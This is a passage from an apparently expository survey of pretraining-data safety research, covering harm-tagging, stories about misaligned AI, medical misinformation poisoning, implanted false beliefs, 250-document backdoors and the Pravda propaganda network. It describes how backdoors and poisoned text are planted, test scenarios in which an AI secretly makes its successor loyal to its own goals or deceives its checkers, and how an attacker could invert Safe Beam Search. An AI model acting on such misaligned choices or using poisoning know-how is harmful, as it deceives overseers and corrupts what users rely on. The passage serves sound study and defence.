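Deleting every page with any sign of harm made the model slightly worse than leaving the data unfiltered. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model that has never seen harmful text doesn't learn how to respond to it. This explanation fits the 4chan experiments of Li and colleagues, though a five-point gap between two training runs could be partly due to chance. The filter was also extreme, since it dropped even pages that scored only 1 out of 5.

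Moral education lowered the rate the least, by 5.1 points, although the paper credits it with the largest gain. Refusals lowered the rate by 8.5 points, and rewritten pages lowered it by 10.2 compared with deletion alone. The tag and the search together lowered it the most, by about 12 points. Because the team added the parts in a fixed order, these figures don't show what each would do by itself. Moral education might have lowered the rate more if it had been added before the refusals.

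Straight after pretraining, the unfiltered model completed 44% of harmful prompts and the full version 11%. Chat training then brought all the models close to zero, so a developer who tested only at that point would have concluded that the pretraining data didn't matter. Further training on mathematics problems brought back much of the unfiltered model's compliance.

Teaching the model the tag only during chat training worked much less well. After the mathematics fine-tuning, attacks succeeded about 30% of the time, compared with about 8% when the tag had been in the pretraining data.

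But GSM8K is a mild test. *Deep Ignorance* fine-tuned these researchers' model to comply with harmful requests and found that filtering gave it little protection.

General ability hardly changed. The average over nine standard tests was 42.8% for the unfiltered model and 42.9% for the model trained with rewriting, refusals and moral education. But the scores don't support the claim that rewriting preserves facts that deletion loses. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, the unfiltered model scored 35.2%, the model trained only on safe pages 34.6%, and the one that also had rewritten pages 33.0%. The differences are small, but if the claim were right, adding rewritten pages should have raised the score rather than lowered it.

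### The harmful text is still in the model

A model trained on tagged text learns the harmful content along with the warning. Anyone who downloads the weights can generate text without the search that discards candidates with a high tag probability. An attacker might even reverse the search and keep the candidates with the highest tag probability, since the model has learned from the tags to recognize the text the attacker wants.

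Maini and colleagues argue for safer pretraining because "alignment is not unlearning", meaning that safety training after pretraining suppresses harmful abilities without removing them. The tag also only suppresses them, since the model still trains on the text it marks, but this suppression seems more durable, at least against harmless fine-tuning.

As with adding 4chan posts, this matters more for dangerous knowledge than for abuse. A rewritten virus protocol that kept the facts would still be dangerous, and a warning tag would help only while the user left the search on. Attack success rates measure whether a model complies, not whether its answer would work, so the table above provides no evidence on this case. For weapons knowledge, it is still better to use the classifier to delete text.

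### When to start

Maini and colleagues used the altered data from the first step of pretraining. An overlapping team tested later starts in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), using the same kind of model and 600 billion tokens. They trained three models on safe pages alone for the first 0%, 20% or 60% of the tokens, then added the rewritten pages, refusals and tags. They trained a fourth model only on safe pages.

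The best starting point depended on how the model generated its answers. With ordinary sampling, the models that started at 20% or 60% were the safest after pretraining and after chat training. After fine-tuning on mathematics, starting at about 20% worked best. With Safe Beam Search, starting from the beginning was best at all three stages.

This makes sense if the search depends on the model reliably associating the tag with harmful text, since more practice should strengthen that association. A simple classifier applied to the models' internal activations also separated harmful from safe text most cleanly when the tags were present from the start. It is harder to explain why waiting helps under ordinary sampling. Sam and colleagues suggest that a model may need a stable understanding of language before it can learn from the safety examples, but they didn't test this.

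An attack called GCG complicates the advice. It automatically searches for a string of characters that makes a model comply when added to a harmful request. Against this attack, Safe Beam Search worked better when starting at 20% or 60%, while the starting point made no clear difference to ordinary sampling. A developer who runs Safe Beam Search on its own servers would therefore have to decide which threat to prepare for. For an open-weight model, where users choose how to generate text and often fine-tune the model, 20% seems most sensible.

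These results are tentative because a model that starts training on the altered text later also sees less of it. Sam and colleagues point out that more altered text didn't consistently make models safer, so quantity can't be the whole explanation. A cleaner test would give every model the same amount of altered text and vary only when they see it.

The model trained only on safe pages was again the least safe straight after pretraining, which makes the same finding in *Safety Pretraining* less likely to be a fluke. It also scored 6.0% on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, against 12.7% for the model trained on the altered text from the start. This gap is much larger than in the earlier study, and all the scores are far lower, so it remains unclear how much factual knowledge a model loses when unsafe pages are deleted.

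### Text about AI systems that misbehave

Pretraining data includes much text about AI, from descriptions of films about murderous computers to research papers on how a model might deceive its developers. A chat model has been told that it is an AI, so this text might influence how it acts. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether it does. They call an AI system "aligned" if it acts as its developers and users intend, and "misaligned" if it pursues other ends, for instance by deceiving people or resisting shutdown.

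The team used the same model size and amount of text as *Deep Ignorance* and started its baseline from that paper's unfiltered model, but chose different material for the final phase of training. For the filtered version, the team dropped any document that contained one of about 220 terms, such as "HAL 9000", "OpenAI" or "transformer", or that paired a word like "robot" with one like "dangerous" or "kills". This removed 9.3% of the pretraining data and 7.9% of the final-phase data.

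Tice and colleagues adjusted the list until it caught all 230 examples of text about hostile machines that they had collected, so its recall on other text is probably lower. Its precision must be poor, because it includes "transformer", which is the name of both the design behind most language models and a piece of electrical equipment. They accepted the poor precision because they wanted to know what text about hostile machines does to a model, and they don't recommend the list for real products.

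For the supplemented versions, the team left the web text unfiltered and added articles, stories, lectures and other documents about AI systems facing a difficult choice. The system considers a harmful action and decides against it in the favourable documents, but takes it in the unfavourable ones. Other language models wrote almost 15 million of these documents. Each supplemented model trained on only one kind, which made up about 1% of its tokens.

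To test the models, the team had Claude Opus 4.5 write 4,174 questions based on writing about AI safety. Each describes a situation and offers two actions. In one, the model is designing its successor and can either make it follow the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the model's own goals. The team wrote its documents about the situations in the 2,671 questions drawn from articles and similar sources, and held back the other 1,503, which were drawn from textbooks.

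The table gives the percentage of questions on which each model chose the misaligned action. The last two columns are for the article questions after chat training, first without and then with an added instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless.

| Training data | Before, article questions | Before, held-back questions | After, no instruction | After, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45 | 40 | 35 | 34 |
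| Filtered | 31 | 22 | 31 | 28 |
| Unfiltered, plus unfavourable text | 51 | 40 | 27 | 21 |
| Unfiltered, plus favourable text | 9 | 6 | 13 | 9 |
| Filtered, plus favourable text | 4 | 4 | 16 | 7 |

Filtering alone helped, but much less than adding favourable text did. When favourable text was also added, filtering removed another five points on the article questions before chat training. After chat training, filtering improved the result by two points with the instruction and worsened it by two or three points without the instruction. Tice and colleagues conclude that the gain is too small to justify the effort of filtering or the loss of useful text.

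They still think filtering is useful in some cases. For example, detailed descriptions of how developers monitor a model's reasoning might help a model detect when it is being monitored, and adding favourable stories wouldn't remove that knowledge.

Before chat training, the unfavourable text made the model worse on the article questions and no different on the others, but after chat training the same model did clearly better than the unfiltered one. This resembles the 4chan result, where early exposure to bad text made later correction easier. When the team added the unfavourable text only near the end of pretraining, however, the model was still worse than the unfiltered one after chat training, choosing the misaligned action 42 or 43% of the time even with the instruction. Timing mattered here too, and nobody has a good explanation for why.

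Favourable text worked well even when added late. The team trained one finished model on another billion tokens, half of them from favourable documents. After chat training, this model chose the misaligned action 15% of the time without the instruction, compared with 13% for the model trained on about ten times as many such documents throughout pretraining. A developer could try adding favourable text to an existing model's training without paying to train a new one.

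The favourable text lowered average scores on seven ability tests by two to four points. In the worst case, most of the loss came from 11-point drops on each of two tests of science and everyday reasoning. The team trained only one model per condition, so part of the loss may be due to chance.

### What two-option questions can measure

These tests are good at comparing models that differ only in their training data. The team asked each question in eight formats, with the two actions in both orders, so a model couldn't do well just by favouring one letter. The tests also detect real changes in behaviour. Fine-tuning on bad medical advice or reckless financial tips is known to make models behave badly on other subjects too, and after the team fine-tuned its models this way, the models chose the misaligned action much more often.

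The scores are harder to interpret by themselves. Random choice would give 50%, so the unfiltered model's 45% may mean that it barely understood the questions rather than that it had learned to misbehave. It was also the model most likely to pick an answer by its position, which pulls its average over both answer orders toward 50%. Some of the 14-point gap between the unfiltered and filtered models may come from this position bias.

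OLMo 2 and OLMo 3, two public models of about the same size, chose the misaligned action 8% and 13% of the time with the instruction. The team added nothing to their training data, yet these models did about as well as the ones trained with favourable text. More or better ordinary training may therefore be enough to pass this test, in which case the favourable text would matter less for a commercial model than it did here.

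The favourable documents also closely match the test, with about 2,800 for each article question describing an AI system that makes the right choice in a similar situation. The held-back questions rule out simple memorization, but the same model wrote them in the same style on the same subjects. When Tice and colleagues instead used public-domain novels rewritten to include a kind and loyal AI companion, the results were much weaker. They acknowledge that the similarity between documents and questions may be the main reason for the difference.

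A bigger problem is that each question presents an explicit choice and describes the bad option, which in the successor question includes misleading the people who check the system. To answer well, a model needs only to recognize what a good AI system would do in a story. An assistant doing hours of work with real tools might gradually begin deceiving someone without ever facing such a clear choice. The team says its models were too weak for longer tests, and describes the results as measuring inclinations rather than the ability to act on them.

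Evidence on whether the effect lasts through further training was mixed. The differences between the models remained after fine-tuning on about 730 million tokens of Python code and multiple-choice questions. But after fine-tuning on the bad medical, financial or sports advice, all the models gave alarming answers to open questions, and no version of the pretraining data consistently protected against this. One model that had trained on the favourable text recommended "absolute censorship" when asked what it would do as ruler of the world.

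### Removing data by its predicted effect

The classifiers described so far sort text by its content. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) tried to predict how text would affect a model trained on it, and to remove the text responsible for those effects. They used fine-tuning datasets of about 1,000 examples each so that they could train many models to check their predictions.

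Their forecaster estimates the chance that a dataset will make a given model worse in a given way, such as flattering users or deliberately underperforming. It combines four numbers: how often that kind of failure appears after fine-tuning in general, how strongly the dataset pushes toward it, how strongly the dataset pushes toward any kind of misbehaviour, and how often the model already fails. A language model reads the data and estimates the second and third numbers.

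The forecaster scored 0.80 when tested on new datasets and on stronger models than those used to build it. On this scale, 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking of cases by risk. Large language models scored between 0.48 and 0.65 when simply asked for a prediction.

To clean a dataset, the team gives the forecasts to a classifier, which drops the examples that show the predicted problem. The forecasts help with problems that are hard to see in a single example. In a mixed test set, a classifier found 2% of the deliberately poor answers without the forecasts and 21% with them.

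The team then cleaned 1,000 conversations from UltraChat, a widely used chat dataset that had already passed a moderation filter. Forecasting removed 24% of them. On multiple-choice questions, the cleaned data caused less misalignment than the full set in all four models tested, but only by about one percentage point or less. For GPT-4.1, deleting the same number of conversations at random worked better. When the team planted 100 flattering answers among 900 ordinary conversations, the method had a larger effect, cutting the added misalignment by 26% in one model and 59% in another.

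A more realistic test gave no clear benefit. The team had GPT-5.5 hold 1,500 conversations of up to 30 turns with each version of GPT-4.1 and rate how concerning its behaviour was, from 1 to 10. Fine-tuning on all of UltraChat raised the average rating by 0.13 points and fine-tuning on the cleaned version raised it by 0.09, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. In conversations of at most 10 turns, the increases were 0.26 for the full set and 0.31 for the cleaned one, although those conversations covered the different versions unevenly. Chen and colleagues claim only that their method beat discarding half the data at random.

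## Medical falsehoods and the difficulty of telling true text from false

Filters that judge text by its wording or subject would probably treat a page with the wrong dose of a drug the same as a page with the right one. Medicine is a good field for studying how false text affects a model, because wrong answers can injure people and answers can be checked against reference works.

### One false token in 100,000

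In January 2025, *Nature Medicine* published a study by Alber and colleagues at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, on how medical misinformation in a corpus affects the models trained on it. The team examined where the medical text comes from in The Pile, an open corpus that EleutherAI assembled from web pages, papers, books and code. AMPLYFI's company blog post about the study, *data poisoning the silent threat to medical market intelligence and llms*, reports that 27.4% of the medical concepts in The Pile came from "vulnerable" parts such as Common Crawl, where people can publish unchecked claims.

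The team then replaced 0.001% of the training tokens with medical misinformation. According to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review article, harmful completions of adversarial prompts rose by 4.8%. In a corpus of a trillion tokens, 0.001% would be ten million tokens, or about 10,000 web pages of 1,000 tokens each. AMPLYFI puts the cost of an attack like this at under $1,000.

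The 4.8% is the increase in harmful answers, not their share of all answers. Adversarial prompts are designed to draw out bad answers, so the effect might be smaller for a patient asking an ordinary question. The increase is still large for so little text. The team planted the misinformation on purpose, but an honest mistake copied onto as many pages would presumably do similar damage.

The altered models scored as well as before on standard benchmarks. A separate 2025 study, *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, similarly found that models fine-tuned on false medical data scored nearly the same on MedQA, MedMCQA and PubMedQA, three widely used tests of medical knowledge.

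This is probably because such tests spread their questions over all of medicine. If five questions in a thousand concern the subject of the false claims, a model that gets all five wrong loses only half a percentage point, which looks like noise. The tests are also multiple choice, and recognizing the right answer is easier than writing sound advice unaided. To find the damage, a developer would have to ask open-ended questions about the affected subjects, and usually nobody knows which subjects those are.

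### Checking answers against a knowledge graph

Alber and colleagues also built a check based on biomedical knowledge graphs. A knowledge graph stores facts as links between concepts, such as one recording that metformin treats type 2 diabetes. Such a check picks out the medical claims in a model's answer and looks for matching links. If an answer claimed that metformin treats measles, the check would find no matching link and flag the answer.

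The check caught 91.9% of the harmful answers. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports its precision as 81.3% and its F1 score as 85.7%. These figures are slightly inconsistent, since that recall and F1 score imply a precision of about 80.3%. At either precision, nearly one in five flagged answers was harmless.

This check screens what a model writes, so the false claims stay in both the corpus and the model. AMPLYFI also lists common remedies that are insufficient for a deliberately corrupted model: careful prompting, supervised fine-tuning, and retrieval, which gives the model documents to consult as it answers.

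Running the same check over a corpus would probably work badly. If half the answers in the team's test were harmful, the check wrongly flagged about 23% of the harmless ones. At that rate, in a corpus where 1% of medical passages were false, precision would fall to about 4%. A knowledge graph also contains only what its compilers have recorded, so the check can flag a correct new finding as false.

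### Why subject is easier to detect than truth

A word list like the one in *Deep Ignorance* can find most documents about virology because they use the field's vocabulary. False sentences are harder to find this way because they have no distinctive vocabulary. Removing the word "not", for example, can make a true sentence false while barely changing the input to a word-based classifier.

Many documents also contain false sentences for good reasons. Novels and satirical news stories are full of them, a court report quotes a fraudster's promises, and a fact-check repeats the myth it refutes. A filter that judged each sentence separately would remove the myth from the fact-check, leaving readers unable to tell what was being refuted. A model that had never read the myth might also be worse at recognizing it, as Longpre and colleagues found with toxic text.

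Other statements were true when written but are now false. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, a series of experiments on how models store facts, mention a TriviaQA entry that gives Sudan as the largest country in Africa. Sudan was the largest until South Sudan became independent in 2011, and Algeria is now. A filter with current information would have to either reject every older atlas or work out the date of each claim.

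Reference works go out of date too. El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2022), in *On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models*, point out that the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual once listed homosexuality as a mental illness. They argue that most books should therefore count as unverified text. They estimate that English Wikipedia has only about four billion words, a tiny fraction of a large corpus, and a developer can't fill the rest with certified text.

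Fact-checking can't settle some disagreements. El-Mhamdi and colleagues give the example of completing the phrases "vaccines are" and "Republicans are". People would finish them differently, and each would want a model to learn their own version. Medical evidence can settle whether a vaccine prevents a disease but not whether a government should make vaccination compulsory, and a single web page often argues both points.

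Checking even the claims that evidence can settle would take an enormous amount of work. Suppose text contains one checkable claim per 50 tokens. A trillion tokens would then contain 20 billion claims, and a person who spent one minute on each and worked 2,000 hours a year would need about 167,000 years to check them. An automatic checker that cost a tenth of a cent per claim would cost $20 million for a trillion tokens and $400 million for 20 trillion. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, a 2026 review of medical uses, calls comprehensive screening by experts impractical and too expensive.

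Checking would actually take less work because many claims appear repeatedly on the web, and a developer could check each distinct claim once. But recognizing the same claim in different words also takes compute, and this approach would save the least work on obscure claims, which are the hardest to check.

The checker's errors also add up across a page. At the same rate, a page of 1,000 tokens contains 20 claims. If the checker wrongly rejected 1% of true claims, and its mistakes were independent, about 18% of completely accurate pages would have at least one claim rejected. Dropping only pages with several rejected claims would keep most of these accurate pages, but would also let through a long, careful article with one dangerous error.

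### What quality classifiers measure

Popular quality filters don't check claims against evidence, so they can let false text through. FineWeb-Edu is a subset of FineWeb chosen by a classifier that was trained on ratings from a Llama model and scores pages for educational value. DCLM's fastText classifier scores pages by how closely they resemble answers to instructions and popular explanations from a Reddit forum. A clear, well-organized lesson on curing infections with homeopathy could score well on both.

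Text written in an educational style is probably somewhat more accurate than other text. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) provide a small, unintended test of this in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*. They trained 1.6-billion-parameter models on DCLM text and tested them on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Selecting the text more strictly with DCLM's classifier raised the score from 35.2% to 37.8%, but so did training on 50% more text without the stricter selection.

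The test may understate the classifier's effect, because DCLM's developers had already used the classifier to choose the corpus. But the team trained only one model per setting, and a difference of 2.6 points on this test could be noise. These results offer little evidence that a developer can rely on a quality filter to remove misconceptions.

### Labelling the source

A developer can avoid judging claims by keeping the text and labeling its source for the model. Web corpora usually record each page's address, so adding the label takes almost no work. If some sources are more useful than others, the model might learn to give them more weight.

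Allen-Zhu and Li tested this with invented biographies, each giving a person's birth date, employer and a few other details. An eighth of the training tokens came from useful biographies, which the model saw 100 times each. The rest came from "junk" biographies, drawn from a pool of 100 million people, most of whom the model saw once or not at all. With the junk included, the model stored 20 times less useful knowledge. The loss fell to a factor of three when the model saw each useful biography 300 times, and to a factor of 1.3 when it saw each one 1,000 times.

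They then put the same special token at the start of every useful biography. With 100 exposures, the loss fell from a factor of 20 to a factor of two, and with 300 it disappeared. The model learned from the training data alone that text after the token was worth storing. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that a domain name such as wikipedia.org would serve the same purpose for web pages.

This is good evidence that labels help a model store facts, but it isn't evidence about truth. The junk biographies were no more false than the useful ones, just too rare to learn. The token marked text that was repeated often, and a propaganda site also repeats the same few lies often. In another version of the experiment, the junk consisted of only 1,000 people's biographies repeated constantly, and it did no harm to the useful knowledge. This suggests that repeated junk takes up little storage space, but a model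 would presumably learn a lie repeated that often very well, and differential privacy's limit on any single document's influence wouldn't prevent it.

Gao and colleagues tried labels on real web text. For the first 90% of training, they put the site's domain name in front of each page but didn't train the model to predict it. For the last 10%, they left the names out so the model would also work without them. A model trained this way on 160 billion tokens matched the average test score of an ordinary model trained on 240 billion. On TruthfulQA, it scored 3.3 points higher than an ordinary model trained on the same amount of text, though this difference could again be noise.

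Scrambled addresses also worked, so the model doesn't need to understand the name "wikipedia.org". The label seems to help mainly by grouping pages by source.

The labels also gave users some control over the finished model. The model answered 60.9% of a set of common-sense questions correctly when the questions were preceded by the address of factmonster.com, a trivia site, compared with 54.7% with no address and 53.6% with the address of 4chan's message boards. Putting Wikipedia's address first made the model's writing less toxic. But whoever writes the prompt chooses the address, so a user can also choose 4chan's.

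Labels may also make models worse at handling short prompts. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) trained models with and without labels on artificial text generated from formal grammars. When a prompt was short, the models trained with labels did worse, because they had relied on the label to identify the kind of text and were worse at working it out from a few words. With longer prompts, they did as well as the others. This could matter in practice because many people type short questions and don't name a source.

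Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model can learn that one source is wrong more often than another, which none of the experiments above did. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, they fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter model on statements that gave famous people made-up aliases, for instance that "xyz" means Cleopatra. Each statement began with one of two random strings, which stood for two sources. The training data also included questions about the aliases, with answers that always agreed with statements from the first source and always contradicted those from the second.

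The researchers then trained the model on new statements from both sources, without questions and answers. When they asked about the new aliases, the model was more likely to answer as if the first source were right. It had apparently learned which source to trust and applied this to claims it could not otherwise check. The effect became noticeable in models with about a billion parameters and grew with size, which is encouraging for much larger models.

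The difference was small, though, and the model also absorbed some of what the unreliable source claimed. In one test, statements beginning with a string the model had never seen influenced it even more than those from the reliable source, and Krasheninnikov and colleagues can't explain why. Real sources are also harder to rank than these two, since a newspaper may be reliable on elections but poor on nutrition. The effect shrank when the researchers made the link between string and accuracy less consistent.

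### When the training text is marked as false

Recent experiments suggest that a more direct label, stating that a document is false or fictional, works poorly. If models took such warnings into account, a developer could keep myths and propaganda in the corpus and attach a correction.

An Ars Technica report from May 2026, *LLMs believe false statements even after explicit warnings that they're false*, describes a study of six false claims, one of them apparently that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres in 2024. Researchers trained models on documents that contained the claims and statements that they were false. The models still answered questions as if the claims were true. When asked how a person who runs 100 metres in 12 seconds would do against Sheeran, they predicted that Sheeran would win easily.

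Repeating the warning many times didn't prevent this, and neither did presenting the documents as fiction or as coming from a debunked conspiracy website. Adding a specific correction, such as the name of the real winner, worked better but still left an average belief rate of 39.9%.

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, had found something similar with documents written to implant false facts. For each false claim, they fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 documents about it, mixed with the same number of ordinary web pages. One claim was that cakes should be baked at 450°F instead of 350°F. Marking the documents as false weakened the model's belief only for claims that flatly contradict basic knowledge, such as a wrong law of gravity.

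These beliefs affected more than answers to direct questions. The team tested the cake model on tasks such as writing code for a smart oven and estimating a bakery's equipment maintenance costs. Across most kinds of claims, models trained this way used the false fact in related tasks and defended it in arguments with a second model. They mostly kept to it even after the team told them they had just been trained on something false. A model that has absorbed a plausible medical myth may therefore be hard to correct in conversation.

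The model in the alias experiment may have learned to distrust the unreliable source because the questions and answers repeatedly contradicted it. Ignoring that source helped the model predict the training text. By contrast, a document that tells a detailed story about Sheeran's race and adds that the race never happened gives the model plenty of practice at predicting the story. The warning changes little about what comes next in the text.

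Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, found that training on documents about one false fact made their models worse at telling real things from invented ones, such as a made-up river, even though scores on three standard ability tests hardly changed. They then trained a single model on documents about thousands of false facts, placing each fact in a marked field before its document. With this label, the model kept most of its ability to tell real things from invented ones.

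The model seems to have learned from the label that a document's content depended on the field before it. But the field contained the exact claim each time, and the researchers added true facts and ordinary instructions to keep the model stable. A developer would have to find every false claim on the web to label them all this way, and could then delete them instead.

### Who decides what is true

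Any filter or label for truth needs a standard, and the developer chooses it. The main objection is that one company then settles disputed questions for everyone who uses its model. The psychiatric manual shows that this is a danger even when the developer means well and follows the experts, because a filter based on the old edition would have removed the articles that turned out to be right. Users could not have seen what was missing, whereas they can at least read and dispute a model's answer.

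In *How to Manage Misinformation in Large Language Models*, Ferentinos, Tubiana and colleagues (2026) favour filtering and suggest several rules. Developers could give extra weight to authoritative sources on sensitive topics, or give less weight to medical pages that rely heavily on journals with a low impact factor, a measure of how often other papers cite a journal's articles. The second rule is easy to apply, but it measures prestige and would count against research on diseases that few well-funded laboratories study.

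Their best argument is that leaving the corpus alone isn't neutral either. On social media, posts that question medical science tend to spread further than posts that support it, so they can be overrepresented in training data. On an obscure subject, a group that publishes a few professional-looking pages may become the main source. Without a filter, the people who publish the most have the most influence over what the model learns. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a developer can avoid the choice, but it doesn't show that the developer will choose well.

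A narrower filter would reduce the risk by removing only false claims that evidence has clearly settled, such as that bleach cures infections, and leaving political and moral disputes in the corpus. Ferentinos and colleagues also advise caution with political speech. But what counts as settled changes during an emergency. Experts are most likely to change their minds in the first months of an epidemic, which is also when people most want protection from false claims.

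Developers could also let outside organizations make some of the decisions. Ferentinos and colleagues propose checking content about sub-Saharan Africa with local organizations such as Africa Check, and paying them for the work. Local fact-checkers know more about their region than developers in California do. But the developer still picks the organization, which may hesitate to criticize the developer's models if it depends on the developer's money.

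Source addresses avoid much of the objection because nobody has to judge whether a claim is true, and the dissenting article stays in the corpus. But they also do the least to counter falsehood, since a model may learn to trust whichever source is most consistent.

Publishing the rules for filtering medical claims would let outsiders challenge them. There is a fair case for keeping weapons filters secret, but a much weaker one for medical filters. A list of rejected medical claims might help a propagandist reword a few of them to get past the filter, but it would also let doctors and patients point out the ones that are true.

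## Planted documents and why a small number can matter

In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 documents could plant a simple behaviour in models of every size they tested (*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). The medical study from NYU Langone measured planted text as a share of the training tokens, but these experiments contradict the idea that the share is what counts. If it were, an attacker would have to plant more text every time developers enlarged their corpora, and the largest models should be the hardest to affect.

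### 250 documents at every size

The team trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model got about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using compute efficiently, so the corpora ranged from 12 billion tokens for the smallest model to 260 billion for the largest. The team also trained the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of text. It mixed 100, 250 or 500 planted documents into each corpus and ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

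The planted documents taught models to write gibberish after a particular phrase and to behave normally otherwise. Researchers call this a backdoor, meaning a behaviour that stays hidden until a trigger appears. This one does little harm, and the team could measure it straight after pretraining by having each model continue 300 ordinary passages with and without the phrase.

The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 or 500 planted documents, but didn't work reliably at any size with 100. According to Anthropic's account of the study, 250 documents affected the smallest model latest and least, which is the opposite of what you'd expect if more clean text diluted the planted text.

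The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens. As a share of the smallest and largest models' corpora, that is

$$\frac{420{,}000}{12\ \text{billion}} = 0.0035\% \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{420{,}000}{260\ \text{billion}} \approx 0.00016\%$$

If the 13-billion-parameter model had needed the same share of planted documents as the smallest model, an attacker would have had to plant about 5,400. In a corpus of 20 trillion tokens, that share would be more than 400,000 documents, but if the number needed is constant, an attacker would still need 250.

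Souly and colleagues point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, which could make up for the extra clean text they are trained on. This can't be the whole explanation, because the number of planted documents also mattered more than the amount of clean text when model size was fixed. Another likely reason is that ordinary text almost never contains the trigger phrase, so adding more of it does little to weaken what the model has learned about the phrase.

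The team found the same pattern with a backdoor that made a 6.9-billion-parameter model switch from English to German. It also held in fine-tuning, where the number of planted examples needed barely changed as the clean examples grew from 1,000 to 100,000. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), a smaller fine-tuning study, found that a 7-billion-parameter model needed only 15 planted examples, while a 1.5-billion-parameter model needed 23. The figure of 15 rests on only three training runs.

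### What the experiments leave open

The largest corpus in the study is about a hundredth the size of the largest ones now in use, so applying the figure of 250 documents to current models is an extrapolation. Producing gibberish is also about the simplest behaviour to plant. Anthropic notes that earlier researchers found it harder to make models write insecure code or ignore their safety training, and nobody knows whether a constant number of documents would be enough for those behaviours.

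Souly and colleagues also didn't put their models through chat training. When they kept training the language-switching model on clean text, the backdoor slowly weakened. They added the planted documents to the corpus without running any filters. A quality filter would probably have dropped many of these documents, because they contained long stretches of gibberish.

Earlier work covers some of these gaps. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, studied ten popular datasets and concluded that outsiders could insert content of their choice, although they knew of no real attack. Souly and colleagues cite their estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of the text of Wikipedia. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) gives this route less importance because Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the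 documents in a modern corpus. That is a good objection if the poisoned share of the corpus matters, but if the amount of poisoned text matters, 6.5% of Wikipedia is hundreds of times more text than the 250 documents contained. The paper's other objection, that earlier studies had not checked whether planted text survives a developer's filters, applies in both cases.

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, tested whether planted effects survive chat and safety training. They tried to make models write gibberish, express false beliefs, comply with harmful requests and reveal their prompts. With 0.1% of the pretraining data planted, three of the four effects were still measurable afterwards, and the simplest survived at 0.001%. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found that a harmful behaviour planted in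 pretraining could survive clean later training in AI agents and did so more often in larger ones, though their headline rate counts an attack as successful if it works at least once in 32 tries.

Planting a false belief may work differently from planting a backdoor, because nothing else in the corpus contradicts a trigger phrase. Thousands of accurate articles contradict a false claim about a well-reported war, but there may be almost none to contradict one about an obscure subject.

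### The Pravda network

The Pravda network of pro-Russian sites looks like a real, large-scale attempt to influence chatbots. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that the sites republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers instead of producing original reporting. The American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, concluded that the network was probably aimed at chatbots rather than human readers. Researchers now call this "LLM grooming".

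NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested ten chatbots on false stories from the Moscow-based network. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, reported that the chatbots repeated the stories 33% of the time. According to The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots*, the chatbots debunked the stories in 48% of answers, and the rest were inconclusive.

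Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids*, found a much lower figure. In April 2025 they put 13 prompts to four chatbots, repeatedly and from two countries, and collected 416 answers. Only 5% supported a false claim. Thirty-four answers (8%) cited a Pravda site, and only four of those used the site to back up a false claim.

Alyukov and colleagues blame the Pravda citations on "data voids", subjects on which little reliable information exists. The citations came from questions about very specific claims, such as details of supposed biological laboratories that only Pravda sites had covered. The researchers also criticize NewsGuard for relying on obscure prompts and not publishing the full set.

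The criticism of the prompts is fair for estimating what an ordinary user will see. But a propaganda campaign is most likely to work on obscure questions, and a propagandist can create a data void by inventing an event that no reliable outlet has reason to cover. A data void and deliberate manipulation can therefore both contribute to the same answer. The 5% figure also comes from only 13 prompts, all in English, so it could have been quite different with another set.

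Tests in 2026 have produced an even wider range of results. Pplware's *Desinformação pró-Rússia "engana" chatbots de IA*, a Portuguese news report, describes a January test in which NewsGuard used only five false stories from the network, which by then had 370 sites. Chatbots repeated the stories half the time. The report also says France 24 journalists asked Microsoft's Copilot about a false story that a Danish student had died in an attack in Ukraine. Copilot rejected the story in English and French but confirmed it in Finnish, Danish and Slovene.

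In July, NPR and NewsGuard asked six chatbots 30 questions based on false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that the chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time and failed less often than ordinary search results did. The Global Disinformation Index (GDI) got much worse results with questions chosen from known data voids. In GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large each repeated contested claims in about 70% of their answers, counting answers that repeated a claim with a warning. Claude presented the claim as true in 28% of the answers that repeated one, and Mistral did so in 48%.

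These percentages fit the idea that chatbots are worst at handling claims that reliable sources haven't covered. They don't form a trend, because each test used different questions and counted failures differently.

### Training and live search

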